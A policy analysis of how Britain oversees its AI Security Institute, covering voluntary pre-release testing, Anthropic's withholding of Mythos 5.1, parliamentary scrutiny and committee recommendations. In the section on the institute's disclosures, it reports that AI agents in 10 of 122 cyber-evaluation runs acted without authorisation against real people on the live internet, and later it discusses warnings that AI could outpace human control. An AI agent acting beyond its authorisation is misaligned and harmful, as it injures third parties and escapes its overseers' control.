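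The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked Donelan why the government was not preparing a bill. She replied that every country would have to legislate eventually, but that a British law took about a year to pass and the next models would arrive within six months. She also feared that a hasty law would stifle innovation. She argued that developers could be trusted in the meantime because they had signed the Bletchley agreement voluntarily and had published their safety policies when she asked. Her case for starting without a law was reasonable, but it did not cover what the government would do if a developer stopped cooperating.

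By May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had heard suggestions that some developers had already refused the institute access to their models before release. *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's report, called on the next government to identify any developer that had done so, name it publicly and report its reasons. The committee considered such refusals a breach of the Bletchley agreement. Clark summarised that agreement as a commitment to submit new models to the institute, which was firmer than Clifford's version. The rest of the committee's advice was much broader and included the powers of existing regulators.

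The government could have named developers that refused testing without passing a new law. Doing so might have embarrassed a company that advertised its concern for safety, and it would have shown Parliament how well the voluntary system was working. But a company might also have responded by cooperating less, and a list of refusals would have revealed a good deal about unreleased products. Companies disclosed some information themselves. While the institute still had "safety" in its name, Anthropic announced on the day it launched a new model that it had submitted the model for testing. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called this "a rare move".

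Labour won the July 2024 election, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new government's formal reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the committee's report. Ministers' later answers make it unlikely that the government will publish a list of developers' names. In July 2025 the minister, Clark, was asked how the government would hold companies to the commitments they had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Clark replied that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements", and mentioned no penalty. In January 2026 Narayan declined to say which developers had given early access, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

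Those sensitivities are real, but ministers have not applied the rule evenly. During 2026 they announced that the institute had tested Mythos, Fable, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but the public had to rely on other sources to learn when a developer had not cooperated.

### The model that Anthropic withheld

A government order can quickly end foreigners' access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply. UK AISI had examined both models before release.

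In August, Narayan nevertheless told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He added that ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. But that same month, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what Britain would risk by losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of later Financial Times reporting.

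Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to approved partners. About a week later, Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia reported in the Financial Times that the company had not given it to UK AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. A British government source told the paper that the institute had definitely not tested the model, and that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold it, but the paper could not confirm this. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

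According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the reporters called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That is hard to reconcile with what the science committee heard in 2024. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claimed only that it was the first time for an Anthropic model. Outsiders could have checked both claims if ministers had published the list the committee wanted.

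The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report of the refusal at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said that it could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said that day that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, another company's model, the previous week. Its statement did not mention Mythos 5.1.

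In a letter published later in September, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, The Indian Express reported. The letter did not confirm the reason. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

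A possible explanation emerged towards the end of the month, when news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the justification "Because they're American companies" in its headline description. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later reported that the request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That fits the officials' suspicion, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it.

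British testers could not simply rely on the American review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish the framework it used for AI security. Without it, outsiders could not judge what a favourable result meant.

In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, who announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, though he did not list them all. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His August claim may have been accurate when he made it, but within weeks Britain lost some of that access even though British policy had not changed, and it regained access because another government reversed its decision.

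### Should the institute have a legal right of access?

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded from these events that a law was needed. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", or that companies will disclose incidents or act when the institute disagrees with them about safety. The report lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's protection. A legal right of access could specify the model version, internal records and minimum time that testers must be given. It would also cover developers with poor safety practices, which are the most likely to refuse an inspection because they have the most to lose from one.

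The usual objection is that Britain would struggle to enforce such a right. The committee itself acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that valued its British customers would probably comply. Such a rule would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 at its launch, because no organisation outside the United States had access to it. If American law forbade a developer to share a model while British law required it, the developer would probably follow American law and delay its British release. The delay would make the public safer from that model but would not help British scientists understand it.

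This objection shows that a law would have limits, but it could still be useful. American officials will not block every inspection, and some developers refuse for purely commercial reasons. Making testing a condition of sale could persuade a developer that wants to sell in Britain but would rather not spend a month being tested.

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that it has produced better access than a law would. Developers have given UK AISI early models and help with testing their safeguards because they trust its staff and find the work useful. If this information could be used as evidence against them, their lawyers might hand over only what the statute required. Good relations also give a country without a leading developer some influence. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) credits the institute with keeping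 Britain in touch with the United States and China, but observes that it is treading "a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow.

The worry about trust deserves more weight than the argument about time, because Donelan estimated that a law would take a year to pass, and nearly three years have gone by since she gave evidence. Parliament could reduce the risk to trust by setting a legal minimum, such as access to a pre-release model and a fixed period for testing, and leaving deeper access voluntary. Companies would still have reasons to offer more, since they benefit when government specialists find a weakness before criminals do. A legal minimum would not settle whether the institute should also enforce the rules.

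Ministers had not accepted the case for compulsory testing when an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments. In his written answer, Narayan restated the policy of regulating most AI systems at the point of use and described the institute's job as building evidence about the risks. By 30 November Burnham had gone further, telling the Liaison Committee that he would seek international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, LBC reported. Such an agreement could cover models that a British law alone cannot, but it would need the consent of the American government, which had kept British testers waiting in September.

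## To whom does an AI safety institute answer?

UK AISI answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament for what it does. Parliament has no direct authority over the institute, so MPs who want to know what its scientists found in a model, or why they did not test one, normally have to ask the government that employs those scientists.

### From the scientists to Parliament

The institute's scientists work in the civil service, whose duty is to the government of the day. The institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Above them, Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, is responsible for management and money. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is responsible for policy and speaks for the institute in the Commons. His position depends on the prime minister, Andy Burnham,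 who told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet" but was now extremely relieved that he had, LBC reported.

This chain relies on ministerial responsibility. A minister must explain what officials have done and correct what went wrong, and under the Ministerial Code, ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer their resignation. But a minister may have a stake in the institute's findings. If its scientists concluded that voluntary testing was failing, MPs would normally hear of it through Narayan, who has spent much of 2026 defending voluntary testing.

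The July reorganisation also made it less clear which MPs should question the institute. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee usually scrutinises the Cabinet Office, where the institute now sits. The science committee has followed the institute since 2023. The business committee did most of the questioning in 2026, and can justify this because Narayan is also a minister in the business department. None of these committees has to follow the institute from year to year. The institute's own web page carrying the directors' November letter still placed it in the department that Burnham had broken up four months earlier.

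### What the lack of a statute changes

The acts of Parliament that created the communications regulator Ofcom and the research agency ARIA set out what each body is for, what ministers may tell it to do and what it must report. UK AISI has no act of its own. Donelan, the technology secretary who founded it, described it in the policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* as Britain's "contribution to addressing a shared challenge posed to all of humanity". A later minister can replace that paper with another.

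Peter Kyle showed in February 2025 how much a minister can change alone. He renamed the institute and told the science committee that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. These decisions may have been sensible, but the committee heard about them after he had made them. He promised to keep both Houses informed of the institute's work, though no law required him to.

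The institute's list of risks to study is equally flexible. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute (2026) notes that the list "may change over time" as the institute hears from government, society and the national security agencies. This helps in a fast-moving field, since Parliament would probably have had to amend any list it fixed by law in 2023. But it also means ministers could drop an inconvenient subject without a vote.

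Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office by his own decision, and a future prime minister could close it the same way. MPs could protest, but they could not keep it open by voting it money, because Parliament's approval allows a department to spend but does not oblige it to. A statute would require a minister who wanted to abolish the institute to ask Parliament first, or at least to meet the act's conditions, though it would not make the institute permanent. The act that created ARIA, for example, prevents ministers from dissolving the agency during its first ten years.

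ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, says the government promised in its response to the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. The institute still has no such footing. An act could define the institute's purpose, protect its scientific judgements from ministers and require it to report to Parliament, without giving it power over companies.

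ARIA must produce an annual report and accounts for Parliament. UK AISI has no separate duty to do so, and its results and spending appear in its department's accounts. However, a body set up by statute is not always more open. Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Act does cover the Cabinet Office, and therefore the institute, although officials can withhold information on grounds such as national security and commercial harm.

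Much of what the public knows about the AI Security Institute's work comes from reports it chose to publish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public analysis of its results, appeared after two years of testing. The institute disclosed an accident of its own much more quickly. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber evaluation. According to its *Incident Report*, AI agents in 10 of 122 runs had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published an account and a full technical report on 4 August.

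That was a creditable response, and it came only a week after the discovery. But the institute investigated itself and decided what to release, while Parliament was on its summer break. A legal duty to report would be most useful when the institute or its minister preferred not to publicise a case.

### What ministers disclose in writing

Any MP can put a written question to a department, which publishes the minister's answer. This is the easiest way for Parliament to ask about the institute, and the MP needs nobody else's agreement. But a minister can reply without answering the question, as happened in several exchanges in the spring of 2026.

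On 20 February an MP asked how the science department defined "AI loss of control" and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan replied on 5 March that models might behave "in unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. He said the institute was researching whether AI could evade human control, and mentioned the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research into making AI systems follow people's goals. He gave no definition and did not say whether departments shared one. The MP could not tell whether the government had no definition or did not want to publish one. If it had none, two departments might disagree about whether the same incident was an early sign of lost control.

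The same day, when asked whether the government's modelling of frontier risks was adequate, Narayan said the institute worked with the national security community and would make risk evaluation more rigorous. These were reasons for having an institute, but an MP could not tell from them whether its modelling was good enough.

On 18 March the MP asked, more specifically, what mechanisms gave the institute systematic information about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Narayan answered on 27 March that "close collaboration with industry enables information-sharing", and that developers had fixed many vulnerabilities that the institute found before release. He then repeated his sentence about the Alignment Project almost word for word.

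The minister named no reporting system, and his answer covered AI developers but not the companies that use their systems. If an AI system failed at a water company, the water company would know first, and the developer might never hear of it. Collaboration with OpenAI or Anthropic therefore could not give the institute the systematic information the MP had asked about. The answer suggests that no reporting system existed, because the minister would have had every reason to mention one. But MPs should not have to infer the answer to a simple question of fact.

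In April Narayan told an MP that the institute had tested "over 30 models", the same total he had given the previous October. In the meantime it had published results for at least two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. "Over 30" was presumably still true, but MPs could no longer tell from it how much testing was going on, and an up-to-date total would have revealed no secrets.

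### Getting the director into the room

A committee hearing should overcome some of these problems, because members can repeat a question until they get an answer, but they first need a witness. In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet the institute. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to de Zoete to complain that the request had not been confirmed for almost two months. The committee's staff had just received a response, but it proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away.

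Byrne told de Zoete that the meeting was central to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. He asked for a reply by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan.

De Zoete had some excuse for the delay. The government moved the institute between departments in July, and its staff discovered their own testing accident six days after the move was officially announced. Security was a less convincing excuse. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency, had answered the Treasury Committee's letter in three weeks, although answering a letter is easier than arranging a meeting.

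It is unclear whether de Zoete answered Byrne in writing. On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee publicly invited the institute to its October hearing, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The following day Narayan (2026) replied to a different letter from Byrne, about AI regulation, and wrote that he looked forward to meeting the committee in October. He also confirmed that he had not written to cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before. He explained that he had published an article in *The Times*, and he enclosed a copy to set out the government's approach.

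De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October, about three months after the committee's first request. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), he shared the last of that afternoon's three panels with Little and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the business department. The committee could therefore question the director, the official responsible for his budget and a representative of the other department in which his minister serves. The panel was useful for tracing who was responsible for what, but less suitable for detailed questions about the tests, because de Zoete manages the institute and the scientists who had run the evaluations were not there. It is not clear whether the private meeting that Byrne had originally wanted also took place.

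### Money and audit

The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. The comparison gives some support to a Cabinet Office spokesperson's claim, reported by AJ Bell in September, that the institute is the "best-funded, best-resourced" in the world, but one comparison cannot establish a world ranking.

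The institute's current total funding is hard to work out from the government's announcements. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review, the government's plan for several years of departmental budgets. 10 Downing Street said the £500 million would pay for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to the institute. Ministers had announced £120 million for the institute in October, so MPs would also need to ask whether the £500 million includes it and how many years each sum covers.

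Parliament has limited control over such sums in advance. The Commons approves spending in large departmental blocks and almost never changes them, whereas Australian senators question officials at regular budget hearings and the US Congress can attach instructions to the money it provides. British scrutiny is stronger after the money is spent. The National Audit Office (NAO) audits departments' accounts and examines whether they have spent well. Its head is an officer of the Commons whom ministers cannot direct. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, takes up the NAO's reports and questions the permanent secretary, who is personally answerable for the department's spending. For UK AISI, the permanent secretary is now Little.

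An audit's advantage over the other methods is that the NAO has a legal right to see the departmental documents it needs, so it does not depend on a minister's account of them. Auditors could use that right to examine the institute's agreements with developers and find out how often the institute received a model late or not at all. They could then publish totals without naming a product or describing a weakness. They could also tell MPs whether voluntary testing was giving the institute the access it needed, but not whether it was the right policy, because the law bars the NAO from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives.

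They would also have to decide how to measure success. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing the science department's annual report for 2025–26. The number alone is a poor measure of value, because one serious flaw may matter more than fifty minor ones, and the developers might have found some of the vulnerabilities anyway. The change of department also makes comparison over time harder, since the next annual report on the institute's work should come from the Cabinet Office.

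### The letter of 29 November

Parliament heard the institute's most serious public warning from Burnham, not through any of these methods. De Zoete and Burnikell had sent him the warning in a four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the day before he read from it to the Liaison Committee.

The directors stated as fact that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and said there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They also qualified the conclusion that Burnham read out, that AI could outpace human control, with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain".

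The directors were firmer on safety. They wrote that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were describing a gap in knowledge, not evidence that the techniques would fail, but the gap is worrying if companies intend to build those systems anyway. The directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a Politico report. They also relayed warnings from several authorities and AI companies that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds.

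Some of this caution disappeared as the news spread. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of Byrne's exchange with the prime minister. In it, Burnham reads the passage on recursive self-improvement, then remarks in his own words, between two quotations, that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the letter. Publishing the full text let readers separate the directors' judgement from the prime minister's, which a summary alone would not have allowed.

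The institute's measurements support part of the warning. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These figures are good evidence of rapid progress in one dangerous skill, but weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement, since a model that can break into a network cannot necessarily design a better model.

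Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals in that answer, so MPs could not tell how large the increase was.

In March an MP who asked what "loss of control" meant could not get a definition, but in November the prime minister volunteered the institute's view that control might fail. This was partly because the evidence had changed, especially after the incidents in July. But the letter was also useful to Burnham, who was preparing to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He did not have to publish it, and a prime minister would not have to publish a letter that undermined government policy. That evening No 10 also released a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).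 Because the committees know that the institute's view was set out in a letter, they can now call its directors to explain their reasoning.

### What should stay secret

Some of the institute's findings, such as a working jailbreak, ought to be kept from the public, at least for a time. That need not exclude Parliament, which already has a way of examining secret work. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, oversees the intelligence agencies and sees classified material. It reports to Parliament after the prime minister has had a chance to remove sensitive passages.

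The law lets the committee take on other security work by agreement with the prime minister, so it could hear about the institute's most sensitive results without new legislation if Burnham agreed. Other MPs would have to trust the committee's judgement, and its members could not fully explain that judgement in public. That would still be better than relying entirely on ministers to say whether the testing was adequate.

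Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason for silence, because it mainly protects the developer. It has some public value while developers can refuse testing, but they can also use it to hide embarrassing findings. At the Liaison Committee, Byrne told Prime Minister Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether developers would accept the openness Burnham was proposing. Burnham began his reply by describing his conversations with developers, and said that even they were becoming worried.

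MPs can hold ministers to account for most of this without seeing developers' trade secrets. They could learn a good deal from a yearly count of the models the institute asked to test, the requests developers refused and the serious warnings developers did not act on. The institute could give a committee the names in private.

### Advisers with two jobs

Some senior staff also report to the prime minister without going through the institute's director. In August 2025 Keir Starmer's government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, the prime minister's AI adviser as well. She would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary as adviser and divide her time between No 10 and the institute, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She still held both posts in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British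 lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has been close to Downing Street from the beginning. The same article traces it to a meeting there in 2023 between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

There is a good case for this arrangement, because a prime minister may have to decide quickly about a dangerous model and will decide better with advice from someone who understands the tests. But the government also appointed Leung to help it secure AI's benefits and increase economic growth. A scientist with that job may find it harder to tell the public that a product is unsafe, even if she gives the prime minister frank advice in private. When the institute published its trends report in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified her by both roles and quoted her praise of the report as the most robust public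 evidence of its kind from a government body. MPs would also struggle to question her fully, because officials do not normally disclose the advice they give to ministers.

People who move to AI companies raise a harder problem. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took his job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA. Onwurah also asked Narayan what assessment officials had made of the conflict of interest, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having someone step back from particular decisions. Clifford then resigned from ARIA. The chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the government to publish its assessments and complained that the business department had not told his committee directly about the resignation.

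The same question could arise with the institute's own staff, who know which weaknesses the government has found in rival companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that they earn less than they could in the private sector. The developers they test are also among their most likely future employers. The institute cannot sensibly forbid them to leave, but ministers could publish the rules on how long departing staff must wait before joining a developer, and tell a committee whenever they waive those rules.

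## What have British committees recommended?

Four British committees have made detailed recommendations on AI since 2023. The two that finished before the 2024 general election wanted to keep the existing regulators and give them more money and power, while the two that reported in autumn 2026 wanted an act of Parliament and a new regulator. The recommendations changed partly because of events, and partly because the committees asked different questions and counted different things as harm.

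### What each committee asked

The Commons science committee opened its inquiry in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and asked how Britain should govern AI in general. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2023), came out in August 2023, and its final report in May 2024.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) examined a narrower subject, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). It asked what the government should do about them over the next one to three years. The committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and reported seven months later.

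The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether existing law was enough to protect people's rights as the use of AI spreads. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) records more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The legal scholar Karen Yeung served as special adviser. The witnesses listed in UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* include Google's head of human rights and the chief executive of Locai Labs, a small AI company.

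The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was the last committee to take up the subject, and it worked the fastest. It announced a long-term investigation in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the day after its hearing on 13 October. Members agreed their first report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, though they could also draw on evidence from their earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce.

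The human rights committee gathered more evidence than the business committee, but it held its last hearing in February 2026, before the July hacking incidents. The business committee heard about those incidents soon after they happened, mostly in one afternoon.

| Committee | Question | Evidence | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons science committee, August 2023 and May 2024 | How should Britain govern AI? | A 19-month inquiry, with more than 750 questions to witnesses | Keep regulation by sector; legislate if it proves insufficient |
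| Lords communications committee, February 2024 | What should the government do about large language models in the next three years? | 41 witnesses and over 900 pages of written evidence | More attention to commercial opportunities and near-term risks; compulsory tests for the riskiest models |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Does existing law protect human rights? | More than 70 submissions and ten hearings | An AI Bill with duties graded by risk; bans on some uses; obligations on developers as well as users |
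| Commons business committee, November 2026 | Can Britain manage the risks of the most capable models? | Former AI company staff, developers and officials, plus earlier hearings | An AI Safety and Security Bill; compulsory checks and incident reporting; power to stop development or release |

### When to pass a law

In its interim report, the science committee set out twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet. They were bias, privacy, misrepresentation (such as faked recordings of real people), access to data, access to computing power, models whose workings nobody can explain, open-source models, copyright, legal liability, employment, international coordination and threats to human existence. Some of these conflict. For example, wider access to data can help small developers compete, but the data may include personal information or copyrighted work.

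The government had already decided, in a white paper of March 2023, that existing regulators would apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields. The science committee supported regulation by sector. A good argument for this is that a medicines regulator understands the dangers of a diagnostic tool better than a general AI regulator would. But in August 2023 the committee also asked for a "tightly-focused" AI bill in the next session of Parliament. With an election approaching, members feared that postponing the bill until afterwards would leave Britain behind the European Union and the United States.

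No such bill came. In its final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the next government should be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked ministers to publish their criteria for deciding to legislate and to report to Parliament every quarter on how well the existing approach was working. It still supported regulation by sector, but considered the £10 million ministers had offered regulators to prepare for AI clearly insufficient.

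The request for criteria was the most useful part of this advice. A government that promises to legislate if necessary commits itself to very little unless it says beforehand what would make legislation necessary. If ministers had named a developer's refusal of pre-release testing as a trigger, MPs could have held them to it when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Without agreed criteria, people can treat such an event either as proof that the voluntary system has failed or as a problem for diplomacy.

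The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had said that it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a release. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the committee's MPs also asked the institute to disclose which models it had tested before release, summarise the results and say whether it had requested changes. They wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused the institute access.

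The Lords committee was in less of a hurry for a general AI law. Its immediate priority was accredited standards and common auditing methods, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. Peers also wanted some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, because a regulator that cannot demand information may never learn that a product has broken the rules.

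By September 2026 the human rights committee had concluded that existing law was not fit for purpose. The Information Commissioner's Office, however, had told the committee that the challenges AI posed to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq reports. The office enforces data protection law, so its evidence deserves weight, but that evidence covers only one of the committee's three main concerns. Even if a regulator does its own job adequately, there may be problems outside every regulator's remit that nobody is responsible for.

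Other witnesses were more critical. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* describes evidence that the government's approach would not deal with harms that can spread very quickly. For example, a biased recruitment system can treat every applicant unfairly at every company that buys it, affecting many more people than a biased manager could.

### Which harms to worry about

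The Lords committee's best-known finding was that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, says peers wanted ministers to give more weight to AI's opportunities and to near-term risks. They warned that Britain would otherwise fall behind its competitors and come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

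The committee had asked Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, whether the government wanted to make Britain a centre for safety or to profit from AI. He suggested that this might be "a false dichotomy", according to the transcript published by UK Parliament, because people would adopt AI only if it was safe and deserved their trust. His answer was reasonable, but it didn't address the committee's question about where the government had put its limited money and staff.

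Peers thought fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* lists cyber-attacks, terrorism and child sexual exploitation material among the risks they considered more pressing. They also called for better protection against discrimination and said ministers should settle the dispute over using copyrighted work to train models, changing the law if necessary. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that they also wanted the government to explore building its own secure language model.

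The committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. A few companies had most of the technical knowledge, and a government worried about extreme risks would turn to them for advice. The companies might then recommend rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

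The committee still called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, and said it would be naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. On compulsory testing, it went further than the science committee did three months later. Peers judged a catastrophe that killed large numbers of people in Britain unlikely within three years, but they would not rule it out and were troubled that nobody had agreed on the warning signs.

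The Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned with harm that AI may already be doing to individuals, including serious harm from systems that work exactly as their owners intended. Among its examples were sexualised deepfake images of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason, and facial recognition in public places without consent.

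The human rights committee therefore disagrees with the science committee about models that nobody can explain. In its final report, the science committee accepted that the workings of some models would remain unexplainable, and recommended checking their outputs. That is sensible for a system that looks for tumours, since doctors can compare its results with later diagnoses. It is much less helpful to someone turned down for a job by a system. The system may be accurate for most applicants, but this person needs to know the reason to challenge the decision, and the human rights committee treats the right to an effective remedy as something the law must protect for its own sake.

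### Who should carry the duties

British law applies to AI mainly at the point of use, so an applicant rejected by a discriminatory recruitment tool will normally bring a claim against the employer, who did not design the tool and may be unable to inspect the data behind it. The human rights committee found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to customers, who often have less money and are less able to prevent the harm.

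The human rights committee recommended a duty of due diligence for everybody who designs, develops or deploys AI. Companies would have to look for unacceptable risks to human rights and take steps to prevent them. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, each company's obligations would depend on its role in the supply chain and the seriousness of the risk. For example, a developer might have to test a model for bias, while an employer using it might have to check the results for its own applicants and tell them that AI was involved.

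The duties would also be lighter for low-risk systems. A spam filter and a program that helps decide who receives a benefit may use similar techniques, but a mistake by the benefits program can leave someone without money for food. Grading by risk is harder for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know whether customers will use it to filter spam or to assess benefit claims. A bill would therefore have to specify how much a developer must find out about its customers, and what happens when a customer finds a dangerous new use.

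Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee made 20 recommendations. They include bans on some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, and emotion inference, which is meant to detect people's feelings from cues such as their faces or voices. Ministers would settle the details after a public consultation. They would need to define "inappropriate", because people could apply the word to almost any profiling and companies need to know what they may not sell.

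According to Mondaq, the committee also proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. These terms usually mean AI that matches or far exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. Unlike the other proposed prohibitions, this one would apply to what a developer builds, regardless of how customers later use it. Ministers would need a way to recognise such a system before its developer had finished it, and experts do not agree on one.

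The two earlier committees identified the problem of responsibility but did not solve it. The science committee listed liability among its twelve challenges, and the Lords committee asked for a legal review of it. The human rights committee proposed the principle that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent the harm. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline for a government response passed with no commitments.

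### The ten gaps

The business committee asked what Britain could do if a developer or its model behaved dangerously, and found ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition criticism.

The first gap is that the government has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. Developers told MPs in October that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and assess their own compliance, according to SCL. One company might therefore release a model that another would consider too dangerous, so the committee wanted ministers to set the limits.

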